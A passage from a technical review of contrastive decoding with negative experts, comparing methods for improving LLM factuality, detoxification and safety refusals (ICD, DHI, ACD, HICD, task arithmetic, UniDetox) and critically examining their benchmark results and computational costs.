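| ICD, as Guo and colleagues ran it | 40.5 | 69.7 |
| DHI with w = 0.05 | 41.9 | 72.6 |
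| DHI with w = 0.20 | 40.2 | 69.0 |

DHI beat ICD by 1.4 points on MC1, or about 11 of the 817 questions. But ICD's MC1 score in this table is almost 6 points below the one Zhang and colleagues published, although its MC2 score is about the same. Such a large gap between two runs of the same method makes small differences in MC1 hard to trust.

In the row for w = 0, training ignores the answer tokens, so the expert is the base model tuned on the remaining words of true sentences. It is not trained on false statements or penalized for true ones. Yet subtracting it raised MC2 by 14.1 points, compared with 18.0 for the best version of DHI and 15.1 for ICD. Most of the improvement on MC2 therefore doesn't depend on teaching the expert anything false, and must come from other differences between the two models, such as the expert's lack of chat training and its familiarity with short factual sentences.

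Results eventually got worse as the penalty increased. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline at w = 0.20 to an expert that produces implausible or incoherent text. Huang raises the same concern about negative models in general.

On biographies, DHI scored 68.1 on FActScore, ahead of ICD's 66.3. For this test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the expert on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified, so the score is not evidence for training without falsehoods. With DHI, the model also answered more often, for 41.2 percent of people, and wrote more about each. By the same rough multiplication as before, it made about 660 false statements per 100 people, slightly more than the plain model's 620, and about 300 more true ones.

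### Adding a truthful expert

Liu and colleagues had found that a positive expert made detoxified text more fluent and was essential for a cheerful tone. In *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried using a positive expert to improve factual accuracy. They trained the negative expert on false responses and the positive expert on true responses to the same kinds of instruction, including questions, dialogue and summaries. Each expert contains several small sets of added weights, which the model mixes according to the type of instruction.

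On TruthfulQA, the negative expert helped more than the positive one. MC1 was 39.5 with only the positive expert, 48.4 with only the negative one and 50.7 with both. The positive expert helped more in detecting false information in dialogue replies, where the F1 score was 54.6 with only the negative expert, 62.1 with only the positive one and 65.8 with both. F1 combines the share of false replies that the model catches with the share of flagged replies that are false.

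The recognition scores overstate how well the models did. In a second test of this kind, half of the 600 responses were false. ICD raised F1 from 59.3 to 60.2, and the pair of experts raised it to 62.3, but calling every response false would score 66.7. Accuracy was 43.7 percent for the plain model, 45.0 for ICD and 46.8 for the pair, all below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The models labeled too many true responses as false, and subtraction did little to correct that.

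Yang and colleagues also tested news summaries. ICD raised an automatic measure of factual consistency from 38.8 to 70.3, a far larger gain than in the biographies. Ordinary contrastive decoding reached 67.3 without any false training data, and the pair of experts reached 73.7. A summary can be checked against the article the model is given, so the task tests how well the model uses that article and depends much less on its memory for facts.

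### Clues in the wording

Another weakness of both the training data and the main test is that an answer's wording can hint at whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell true answers from false ones without the questions, using six features of the wording, including length, hedging and whether the answer opened with a negation. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, the classifier was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A quarter of the true answers began with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. The true answers also tended to be a little longer, so a method that cancels the penalty for length would score higher on this test even if it had learned nothing about truth.

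HaluEval's question-and-answer set, which supplied the false answers for ICD, was much worse. The classifier scored 0.973 at ranking its answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mainly because of their length. A negative expert trained on these false answers can learn their length and phrasing as well as their errors. A positive expert trained on the true answers would not cancel this difference in wording.

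TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describes simple rules that could in theory answer 79.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions with the question hidden. One of these rules, picking the odd one out, matters less for negative experts because it requires seeing all the options at once, and MC1 as used here scores each answer separately. In response to *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Evans and colleagues released a new multiple-choice version. *Judging by the Cover* provides a cleaned set of 476 question pairs on which its classifier does little better than chance. Fourteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, so the old test still ranks models reasonably well. It is less certain that it ranks decoding methods well, because a method that shifts probability towards longer or more negative answers could gain much more from the clues than an ordinary model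 does. The results for ICD, RCD and DHI all use the original version.

### Training through the subtraction

In all these methods, the expert is trained without regard to the later subtraction, so it can become very good at producing falsehoods and still be a poor model to subtract. *Achieving Stronger Generation via Simple Contrastive Tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the subtraction in the training loss. Its method, Contrastive Tuning and Decoding (CTD), places 20 trainable vectors in front of the input to turn the target model into its own "correction model". Training adjusts only these vectors, to maximize the probability that softmax(z − αz⁻) assigns to the correct next token. Most of the learning comes from the target model's mistakes, because there is little to change where it is already right. The training data are ordinary instructions with correct responses, sampled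 from the target model's own training data.

On 119 unfamiliar tasks, CTD improved the overlap with reference answers for all six models tested, by 1.3 to 7.1 points on a 100-point scale. Training the same 20 vectors in the usual way, without subtraction, gave poor results. Wang and colleagues say the method adds no new knowledge, and performance fell when they trained on unfamiliar data instead. Most of the tasks concern following instructions, such as writing titles or classifying sentences, so the gains don't show that CTD would make a model more truthful.

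### Newer models

The published results for ICD, RCD and DHI all use Llama 2, and those for ICD also use Baichuan 2 and Mistral 7B. These models were all released in 2023, although DHI appeared in 2026. Much of the gain on TruthfulQA seems to come from the contrast between a chat model and its base version. Chat training has changed a great deal since 2023, so the size of that contrast could be quite different in a current model.

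Related methods have not carried over well to newer models. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and a later version of Mistral 7B, all from 2024. One was DoLa, which subtracts predictions read from an earlier layer of the same model. DoLa had raised Llama 2's MC2 score from 54.6 to 60.8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In the newer tests, it lowered the combined score for truth and informativeness on free answers to TruthfulQA from 44.4 to 39.3 for Llama 3.1 and from 39.7 to 34.3 for Qwen2.5. It also lowered Qwen2.5's FActScore from 40.7 to 28.6. The comparison did not include a negative expert trained on falsehoods. Such an expert differs from an early layer and might do better, but its gains on Llama 2 do not guarantee that.

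## 2024 to 2026: Negative references that need no second full model

A separate negative expert must have the same vocabulary as the target model, and whoever combines the two needs the target's output probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold or return only in part. Both models must also be in memory, and each token takes a forward pass through both. If the negative expert is a fine-tuned copy of the target, as it can be in ICD, it roughly doubles the computation and memory needed. Researchers have therefore tried to get p⁻ from the target model itself by changing its prompt, attention or internal representations.

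### Measured time and memory

The ICD paper gives conflicting figures for the slowdown, reporting none at all in one case and about 1.6 times the plain model's latency in the other. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida measured 1.9 times the plain model's latency in *Learning from Hallucinations* (2025). Llama2-7B-Chat alone used 13.2 GB of memory and took 2.09 milliseconds per token, while ICD used 28.6 GB and took 4.05 milliseconds. Their graphics cards had 24 GB each, so one card could hold the plain model but not both of the models ICD uses. They took these measurements on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where a model can process all the tokens of an answer at once. Generating new text is slower, and the ratio could be different.

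A smaller second model saves less time than its size suggests. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several pairs of ordinary models. A pass took 6.95 milliseconds through Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 3.83 milliseconds through Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The smaller model therefore took more than half as long, with about an eighth of the parameters.

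### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation. A fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that fails the check. The check accepts and replaces tokens at rates that keep the probabilities of the final text the same as without drafting.

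Two earlier methods, SCD and CoS, draft tokens with the amateur, which contrastive decoding has to run anyway. However, the amateur is slow for a drafter, and the subtraction penalises the tokens it favours. Decoupled Contrastive Decoding (DCD) instead drafts with a much lighter module trained to imitate the large model, and runs the amateur only to check the drafted tokens. The table shows results for the Llama pair on MMLU at α = 0.1, with five drafted tokens per round.

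| Drafter | Drafted tokens accepted per round | Time per drafted token | Speed relative to no drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (SCD) | 2.45 | 3.47 ms | 1.34× |
| Lightweight module (DCD) | 1.44 | 0.63 ms | 1.50× |

The amateur's drafts are better, but five of them take 17 milliseconds, which is longer than running each of the two models once. The amateur's drafts also fail the check more often as the contrast gets stronger. With a pair of Qwen3 models at α = 0.5, SCD ran at 0.88 times the speed of contrastive decoding without drafting on MMLU and 0.82 times on news summaries, while DCD reached 1.60 and 1.39 times. DCD's advantage was smaller with a target model of about 70 billion parameters, where it averaged 2.02 times at α = 0.1, compared with 1.79 for SCD and 1.89 for CoS.

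Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried training the lightweight drafter to predict the effect of the subtraction. This helped in only one of four combinations of model and test, where it increased the number of accepted tokens by less than 1 percent. The contrast is usually too small for such a drafter to learn. At 64 percent of positions, the two models' probabilities for the token that contrastive decoding ranked first differed by a factor of less than 1.3, and the drafter's errors were often larger than that.

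Drafting doesn't remove the slowdown from the second model, because a plain model can use drafting too. On GSM8K and MMLU, a plain Llama model with the same lightweight drafter was 1.46 and 1.30 times as fast as DCD. Drafting also saves no memory, since both models stay loaded and the drafter needs memory too. In all these tests, the subtracted model was an ordinary one. The pair closest to ICD's was Llama 3.1's chat model and its base version, for which DCD averaged 1.7 to 1.8 times the speed of contrastive decoding without drafting.

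### A toxic prompt instead of a toxic model

A language model gives insults a higher probability after a page of insults. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) used this to get both experts from an unmodified GPT-2. For p⁻, they put about 900 tokens of racist, sexist and vulgar snippets in front of the text. For p⁺, they used a collection of kind and polite sentences. They then computed a class probability, C = p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻), as in GeDi but from the candidate token alone, and gave each token the weight p × C^ω.

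This needs no second model, but it takes three passes per token, and the toxic prompt filled most of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once. To shorten the prompts, Wingate and colleagues trained a few vectors to change the model's predictions in the same way as the full prompt. These vectors, called virtual tokens or a soft prompt, take the place of ordinary token vectors in the model's input but don't correspond to any words. Compressing one prompt took one to four hours on a single graphics processor.

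A single virtual token often reduced toxicity more than the 900-token prompt did, with no further loss of fluency. Wingate and colleagues suggest that heavy compression keeps the general attribute, toxicity, and discards the details of the examples. The effect was weaker on larger models, the largest of which had only 1.5 billion parameters.

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DETOXIGEN, which puts 100 virtual tokens before the input and trains them to predict about 160,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw, while the model's own weights stay fixed. GPT-2 Large represents each token by 1,280 numbers, so this adds 128,000 trainable parameters to the model's 774 million. The method needs no civil comments or positive expert.

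During generation, the model runs once with the virtual tokens and once without them. DETOXIGEN uses the same 90 percent shortlist as DExperts and gives each token on it the weight

(1 + α)p − αp⁻.

It changes negative results to zero, caps the rest at one, and scales the weights so they add up to one. Niu and colleagues subtract probabilities rather than logits because this worked better in early experiments. At their setting of α = 5, any token whose probability under the toxic prompt is more than 1.2 times its probability under the target drops to zero. In the Derrick Rose example, this would remove "Two" and "Three" and leave "One" with all the probability.

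| Method, with GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.520 | 25 |
| DExperts, both experts | 0.128 | 32 |
| DETOXIGEN | 0.115 | 28 |

The toxicity comparison is doubtful. The first two rows date from 2021, before Jigsaw retrained Perspective, and DExperts scored only 0.021 under the 2023 version. If Niu and colleagues used a similar version to score their own text, DETOXIGEN's text was considerably more toxic than that of DExperts. The fluency result is more reliable because perplexity does not depend on Perspective. DExperts with only a negative expert had a perplexity of 52, so a tuned prompt seems to harm fluency much less than a fine-tuned model does when there is no positive expert to balance it.

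Niu and colleagues also tried pairing models of different sizes from the same family. Using the same model for both roles worked best, and steering the largest model with the smallest worked worst. Wingate and colleagues had found the reverse, with the smallest GPT-2 reducing toxicity most in every case. The two methods differ in both their prompts and their formulas, and neither paper isolates the cause.

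Sharing the weights saves memory, but the model still processes the text twice. A program can run both versions together as a batch. This adds little time for a single user, because the processor spends much of its time loading weights. On a server that already processes many texts at once, the second pass adds much more time.

### Safe and harmful prompts for chat models

For a chat model, the undesirable behaviour is often to comply with a harmful request, and the desired alternative is to refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, train one soft prompt that encourages refusal and another that encourages compliance. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), has five steps:

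1. ChatGPT writes 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.
2. A version of Llama 2 that was fine-tuned without safety examples answers each request three times: with a safe system prompt, with a harmful one and with none. This gives 600 replies.
3. Two soft prompts start out as copies of the hand-written safe and harmful system prompts.
4. Training adjusts the safe prompt to make refusals of harmful requests more likely and compliant replies less likely. The harmful prompt gets the opposite training. Both prompts also learn from replies to the harmless requests, so that the model continues to answer those normally.
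5. During generation, the model runs once with each prompt, and the program subtracts α times the harmful logits from the safe ones.

The loss for each token is −log P in replies to encourage and −log(1 − P) in replies to discourage. Training takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, and the target model's weights don't change. The researchers recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. Their formula leaves out the factor (1 + α), so it also makes sampling more random.

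They tested seven models on 500 harmful requests from five collections. The table gives the share of harmless replies.

| Decoding | Average of seven models | Llama-2-uncensored-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safe prompt only | 71.4% | 50.4% | 92.2% |
| Same, minus the model with no system prompt | 85.4% | 86.2% | 97.6% |
| Same, minus the model with a hand-written harmful prompt | 84.4% | 84.4% | 97.2% |
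| ACD | 92.4% | 92.2% | 97.2% |

The improvement is largest for models with little safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gave harmless replies to at least 98 percent of the requests in each of three collections, so ACD could add at most two percentage points.

The harmful prompt works only in combination with a safe one. Subtracting it from the uncensored Llama 2 with no system prompt made only 15 to 19 percent of replies harmless, depending on the collection. That model complies with most requests with or without the harmful prompt, so the subtraction has few refusals to amplify. Using the trained safe prompt and subtracting the model with no system prompt made 68 to 92 percent of replies harmless, and using both trained prompts made 93 to 96 percent harmless. DExperts had a similar limitation, since subtracting the negative-sentiment expert alone rarely made a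 text positive.

ACD encourages refusal, so it may also make a model refuse harmless requests. The published tests of general ability measure this only indirectly. A judge compared replies to 100 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval with those of an older OpenAI model. With ACD, the share of wins stayed at 83 percent for the uncensored Llama 2, rose from 88 to 89 percent for the uncensored Llama 3, and fell from 92 to 85 percent for Guanaco-7B. Frequent refusals would have lowered the share for the two Llama models. But a model steered towards refusal is most likely to fail on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and ordinary requests include few of these.

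### Reverse prompts without training

A hand-written prompt needs no training data and no access to the model's weights. ROSE, a 2024 method included in Wang and colleagues' survey of decoding, makes chat models safer by contrasting two opposite hand-written prompts. The third row of the table above gives the results for a test of the same idea, which gained 13 points over the safe prompt alone. But subtracting the model with no system prompt did just as well, so telling the model to be harmful added nothing on average.

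Replacing the hand-written harmful prompt with a trained one, while keeping the trained safe prompt, raised the share of harmless responses by 5 to 9 points for the uncensored Llama 2 and by 1 to 3 points for the uncensored Llama 3. Each comparison used 100 requests, so the differences for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

For factual questions, the difference between prompting and tuning was much larger. In the ICD experiments, a negative reference prompted for false information raised Llama 2's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by only 0.3 points, while the fine-tuned expert raised it by 8.7. A prompt can easily get a chat model to comply with a harmful request, but the false answers the model gives on request may have little in common with the ones it gives by mistake.

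### Control tokens for unfaithful answers

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, trained one model to write both faithful and unfaithful answers. The model answers questions at length from supplied documents, and an answer is unfaithful if the documents do not support it. Their method, RHIO, puts one control token before faithful answers and another before unfaithful ones, much as CTRL and GeDi use their control codes.

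To collect unfaithful answers, the researchers switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They targeted retrieval heads, which copy information from the supplied text. Switching off the top 100 retrieval heads reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's faithfulness score from 80 to 36, while switching off 100 other heads reduced it only to 77. The errors made without the retrieval heads resembled the model's normal ones. The researchers generated 5,677 unfaithful answers this way, added faithful answers written by a much larger model, and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 on both kinds. During generation, the model runs once with each control token, and the program combines the logits with the usual formula at α = 0.2.

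| Training and decoding | Faithfulness, 7B | Faithfulness, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Both kinds of answer, no subtraction | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Both kinds of answer, with subtraction | 82.4 | 83.8 |

Most of the gain came from training on labelled bad answers, which adds no computation during generation. The subtraction added only 2 to 3 points. It also made the 13-billion-parameter model's answers less complete on one set of questions, where the share of important points they covered fell from 48.1 to 42.8 percent.

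Each model improved more when trained on its own damaged output than on the other model's, and swapping names and relations in correct answers gave little benefit. RHIO therefore still needs realistic negative training data. It also changes the target model, so it loses one of the main advantages of steering during decoding.

### Damaged attention as the negative reference

*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a damaged copy of the model and requires no training. The method first uses questions with known right and wrong answers to estimate how much each attention head contributes to the model's predictions, then selects 30 or 70 heads, depending on the task. During a second pass, those heads give equal attention to every earlier token, so they pass on an unweighted average of the text. The program then contrasts the normal predictions with those from the second pass.

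Using the damaged copy as the negative reference worked well on tasks where the answer depends on the supplied text. For LLaMA-7B, accuracy rose from 77.6 to 84.2 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and from 51.4 to 55.8 percent on OpenBookQA with the relevant scientific fact supplied. When the negative reference was instead a prompt asking for made-up information, accuracy was 80.3 and 53.1 percent, respectively.

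The HICD figures are probably somewhat too high, because Jiang and colleagues chose the heads separately for each task and reported the best of several runs. When the heads were chosen on other tasks, accuracy was 80.4 to 83.4 percent on HellaSwag and 52.2 to 54.4 percent on OpenBookQA.

A simpler reference can work as well when the model has a document to work from. Context-aware decoding subtracts the predictions the same model makes without the document. On summaries of news articles by LLaMA-7B, context-aware decoding raised a measure of factual consistency from 47.2 to 60.4, and HICD raised it to 61.3. With Llama 3, context-aware decoding was slightly ahead, 63.2 to 62.4. Unlike HICD, it doesn't need labelled questions or a search for the right attention heads.

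HICD's results on TruthfulQA are not evidence for subtracting a damaged model. The best setting there for LLaMA-7B was α = −6. Putting that into (1 + α) log p − α log p⁻ gives

6 log p⁻ − 5 log p,

which is the standard formula at a contrast strength of 5 with the two models' roles reversed. It treats the damaged copy as the target and subtracts the normal model. MC1 rose from 23.6 to 25.5, while the hand-written prompt reached 28.0. For Llama 2, HICD lowered MC1 from 28.5 to 24.0, although MC2 rose from 43.3 to 51.3.

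These experiments suggest that getting a model to use the text it is given doesn't require a tuned negative expert, since hiding or blurring that text produces the relevant errors. When the answer must come from the model's memory, neither a prompt nor damaged attention has come close to the gains reported for ICD.

### An anti-expert inside the model

All the substitutes so far still run the model twice. The in-model anti-expert of Kadotani and colleagues builds the correction into a single pass. Each layer of a language model contains a small network, known as an MLP, that transforms the internal representation of each token. The method adds a narrower network beside it and changes the layer's output to

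MLP(h) + σy,

where h is the input to the layer's MLP and y is the output of the added network. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the input to the added network, so that it acts mainly on tokens that affect whether a statement is true.

The value of σ selects one of three modes. At σ = 1, the model should give false answers, and at σ = 0 it is the original model. At σ = −1, the layer subtracts y, which should push its output in the truthful direction. Users run the model only at σ = −1.

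Reversing a direction that produces falsehoods does not automatically produce truths, because later layers transform the result in complicated ways. Kadotani and colleagues therefore train the two modes together, on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval. Half of the answers train the false mode in the usual way, and the rest train the truthful mode to match the probabilities that ICD's formula would give. Without the truthful-mode training, MC1 was 36.4, slightly below the plain model's 37.0.

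*ハルシネーションから学ぶ* (門谷, 西田 and 西田, 2026), the Japanese version of the paper, explains that those target probabilities come from the model's own original and false modes. Both versions measure how far the truthful mode is from the target, but they write the two distributions in opposite order. The measure is not symmetric, so anyone reproducing the method will train the model differently depending on which order they follow.

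A separate negative expert is needed only during training. The program uses it to find the tokens that affect truthfulness, defined as those to which the expert gives at least e (about 2.7) times the probability that the original model does. Only these tokens count in training the two modes.

The method uses 1.4 times the plain model's memory, compared with 2.2 times for ICD, and takes 1.2 times as long per token, compared with 1.9 times for ICD. (The 2025 abstract gives 1.2 times for memory, but the measured 18.4 GB is 1.4 times the plain model's 13.2 GB.) The method is also substantially less accurate than ICD. Each cell below gives MC1, then MC2.

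| Target model | Plain | With ICD | With the in-model anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.0 / 54.6 | 46.3 / 69.1 | 40.0 / 57.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3 / 54.8 | 40.1 / 73.7 | 38.2 / 59.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 / 59.9 | 44.8 / 79.0 | 43.1 / 63.6 |

On Llama 2, the single-pass version keeps about a third of ICD's gain on MC1 and a sixth of its gain on MC2. On the two newer models, it keeps more than half of the gain on MC1, partly because ICD improves MC1 by only 4 to 5 points on these models, compared with 9 on Llama 2. ICD's gains on MC2 are larger on the newer models than on Llama 2.

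Kadotani and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so the effect on written answers is unknown. The single pass produces just one probability for each token, so anyone who wants to use the ratio p/p⁻ to flag possible errors would have to run the model again in its original and false modes, losing the time saved.

### Costs and gains compared

The memory and time figures below are relative to the plain model. Where a paper gives no comparable measurement, "one model, two passes" describes what its method requires. The gains come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

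| Negative reference | Data | Training | Memory and time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate expert (ICD) | 10,000 false answers | Fine-tuning a second model | 2.2× memory, 1.9× time | MC1 from 37.0 to 46.3 |
| Toxic soft prompt (DETOXIGEN) | About 160,000 toxic comments | 100 virtual tokens | One model, two passes | Perplexity of 28, compared with 32 for DExperts; toxicity scores hard to compare |
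| Safe and harmful soft prompts (ACD) | 600 replies to 200 requests | Two soft prompts, a few minutes | One model, two passes | Harmless replies from 71% to 92% |
| Hand-written harmful prompt | None | None | One model, two passes | Harmless replies from 71% to 84% |
| Control tokens (RHIO) | 5,677 unfaithful answers, plus faithful ones | Fine-tuning the whole target model | One model, two passes | Faithfulness from 73.0 to 82.4, of which 2.3 points from subtraction |
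| Damaged attention (HICD) | Questions with right and wrong answers | None, but a search for heads | One model, two passes | HellaSwag from 77.6% to 84.2% |
| In-model anti-expert | 10,000 false answers | An added network in every layer, plus a temporary negative expert | 1.4× memory, 1.2× time | MC1 from 37.0 to 40.0 |

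## 2025 to 2026: Using the subtraction to write training data

Most methods so far repeat the subtraction for every token they generate. A developer can instead subtract once and keep the result, either by changing the target model's weights or by generating text with the subtraction and training models on that text. The finished model then runs alone at its normal speed.

### Subtracting weights

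Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took the first route. Write θ for the target model's weights and θ⁻ for the weights of a copy fine-tuned on toxic text. They call the difference, τ = θ⁻ − θ, a task vector. The edited model has the weights

θ − λτ,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. For toxicity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They then generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with the classifier Detoxify. They used the largest λ that kept perplexity on Wikipedia articles within 0.5 points of the original model's.

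| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Minus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size. Simply training a model against toxic text is not a practical alternative because the result no longer works as a language model, as the last row shows. The edit was weaker on smaller models, lowering the toxic share from 4.3 to 1.8 percent for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent for GPT-2 Small.

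In experiments on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues also found that subtracting a task vector removes less of an ability when fine-tuning had added little to it. A model that already behaves badly barely changes when it trains on more examples of that behavior, so its task vector is a poor guide to the direction to move away from.

### When the two subtractions agree

Subtracting weights and subtracting logits are different operations because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Suppose a logit equals the square of a single weight, which is 1 in the target model and 1.5 in the negative expert. The logits are then 1 and 2.25. Subtracting logits at α = 1 gives 2 × 1 − 2.25 = −0.25. Subtracting weights at λ = 1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a logit of 0.25. If the negative expert's weight is only 1.1, the results are much closer, with 0.79 from subtracting logits and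 0.81 from subtracting weights.

For small changes, then, the two operations nearly agree. If the logits move in a straight line as the weights move along τ, the edited model's logits are

z − λ(z⁻ − z) = (1 + λ)z − λz⁻,

which is the usual formula for subtracting a negative expert, with λ in place of α. Ilharco and colleagues tested a related prediction by averaging the weights of pairs of image models. The accuracy of the averaged model closely followed that of a system that combined the two models' outputs, with a correlation of 0.99. But an average lies between two trained models, while subtraction moves to a point beyond the target, where no training has taken place.

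Lu and colleagues tried subtracting both the negative expert's predictions and its weights on the same language models, and their settings suggest that the two methods agree only when the subtraction is small. For Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, subtracting the predictions at α = 1.5 gave a perplexity of 29, while subtracting the weights at only λ = 0.14 raised it to 276. They therefore had to keep λ between 0.04 and 0.14 for all their models, and at 0.04 the edit had no measurable effect on LLaMA2-7B's toxicity.

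*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) also found that plain task vectors fail on LLaMA2-7B. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic vector shares with the vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting it damages other abilities before it removes much toxicity. It proposes comparing the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracting only what is unique to the toxic one. A positive expert serves a similar purpose when predictions are subtracted instead of weights.

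### UniDetox: 640 texts for every model

A task vector fits only models with the same architecture. UniDetox, the method of Lu and colleagues, stores the subtraction as ordinary text, which any language model can train on. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. This copy is the negative expert.
2. Generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens from an empty prompt, sampling each token by the score log p − log p⁻ with a plausibility threshold of κ = 0.1.
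3. Fine-tune any model on the 640 texts with the usual next-token loss.

The theory behind it uses the same straight-line approximation. Let g(x) be the gradient of the target's log-probability for a text x, which is the direction in which the weights move when the model trains on x. To a first approximation,

log p(x) − log p⁻(x) ≈ −τ · g(x).

The score is therefore high for texts whose gradient points away from the toxic task vector, and training on them should move the weights in roughly the same direction as task arithmetic. This argument covers one small training step on GPT-2 XL itself. Actual training took 3,000 or 5,000 steps of eight texts each, so each text appeared about 38 or 63 times. The derivation doesn't imply that the texts will work on a model with different weights, so only experiments can establish whether they do.

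The table compares the methods on three larger models. Each cell gives the toxicity probability, the perplexity and the MMLU score. The prompts are statements about social groups from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. The toxicity probability is defined as in the DExperts experiments, using Perspective scores.

| Method | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.68 / 17.3 / 34.4 | 0.44 / 10.7 / 39.3 | 0.42 / 8.6 / 41.7 |
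| Negative expert during decoding | 0.44 / 28.2 / 35.4 | 0.11 / 28.7 / 37.9 | 0.26 / 9.9 / 39.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.44 / 25.9 / 30.7 | 0.37 / 32.7 / 29.9 | 0.42 / 9.4 / 41.0 |
| Plain GPT-2 XL samples | 0.48 / 21.4 / 34.2 | 0.33 / 17.2 / 34.5 | 0.42 / 8.4 / 37.8 |
| UniDetox, low learning rate | 0.37 / 16.6 / 34.1 | 0.20 / 31.6 / 33.6 | 0.35 / 9.0 / 37.3 |
| UniDetox, high learning rate | 0.13 / 10.6 / 30.2 | 0.17 / 7.9 / 34.0 | 0.14 / 7.7 / 36.3 |

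At the high learning rate, UniDetox reduced toxicity most on OPT and LLaMA2. The negative expert reduced it more on Falcon, including by Detoxify score (0.30 against 0.33 for UniDetox), although the paper describes UniDetox as best on all three models. The negative expert also preserved more of the MMLU score on every model.

UniDetox's low perplexities are partly due to more repetitive text, which is easier to predict. The number of different two-word sequences in its continuations, adjusted for length, fell from 0.42 to 0.24 for LLaMA2 and from 0.43 to 0.23 for Falcon.

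The tuning method also favoured UniDetox on GPT-2 XL. Lu and colleagues tuned the other methods to keep perplexity close to UniDetox's, which was 15.2 at the low learning rate, below the unsteered model's 17.3. As a result, they ran the negative expert at α = 0.1, the weakest setting they tried, whereas the DExperts paper had used 2.0.

### What plain samples already do

Fine-tuning on any 640 inoffensive texts might make a model less toxic. To test this, Lu and colleagues sampled 640 texts from GPT-2 XL without subtracting anything and trained the same models on them. The plain samples lowered OPT's toxicity probability from 0.68 to 0.48, nearly two thirds of the reduction that UniDetox achieved at the same learning rate. They achieved a little under half of UniDetox's reduction for Falcon and none of it for LLaMA2.

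The differences were smaller when measured with Detoxify. At the low learning rate, LLaMA2 scored 0.55 with UniDetox and 0.57 with plain samples, and GPT-2 XL scored 0.46 and 0.48. The contrast seems to help, but not much on these two models.

UniDetox reduced toxicity most at the high learning rate, but there is no plain-sample control at that rate, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA2's fall from 0.42 to 0.14 came from the subtraction and how much from training at a higher rate on a few hundred short articles. At the low rate, LLaMA2's MMLU score fell by about four points whether it was trained on text written with the subtraction or on plain samples. The loss of knowledge therefore probably comes from training a stronger model on GPT-2's writing.

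The texts' average Detoxify score is 0.003, compared with 0.008 for the plain samples, and both are close to zero. Most of the published examples read like news or blog posts, including one about a woman who works for a soccer club and another about a motorcycle trip. "Mr" is the texts' most characteristic word, and "Ms" and "declined" also rank high. None of the three is among the top 100 for the plain samples. Hate speech contains little newspaper prose, so subtracting a model of hate speech favours that style, and there is no positive expert to cancel the effect.

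The models also learned the style. Given a statement about bisexual people, GPT-2 XL and OPT continued it like a report on a newly published study. This is a safe way to continue a hostile sentence, and it may explain part of the improvement.

UniDetox worked poorly on a model that already had safety training. At the low learning rate, it raised the toxicity of LLaMA2's chat version, as measured by Detoxify, from 0.39 to 0.44 and cut its MMLU score from 43.4 to 34.6.

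### Does the text carry the difference between two models?

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more directly in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*. They subtracted a base model from its own chat version while the chat version answered about 250,000 user requests, then trained other models on the answers. The same derivation applies, with the weight change from chat training in place of the toxic task vector, although the base model isn't a negative expert.

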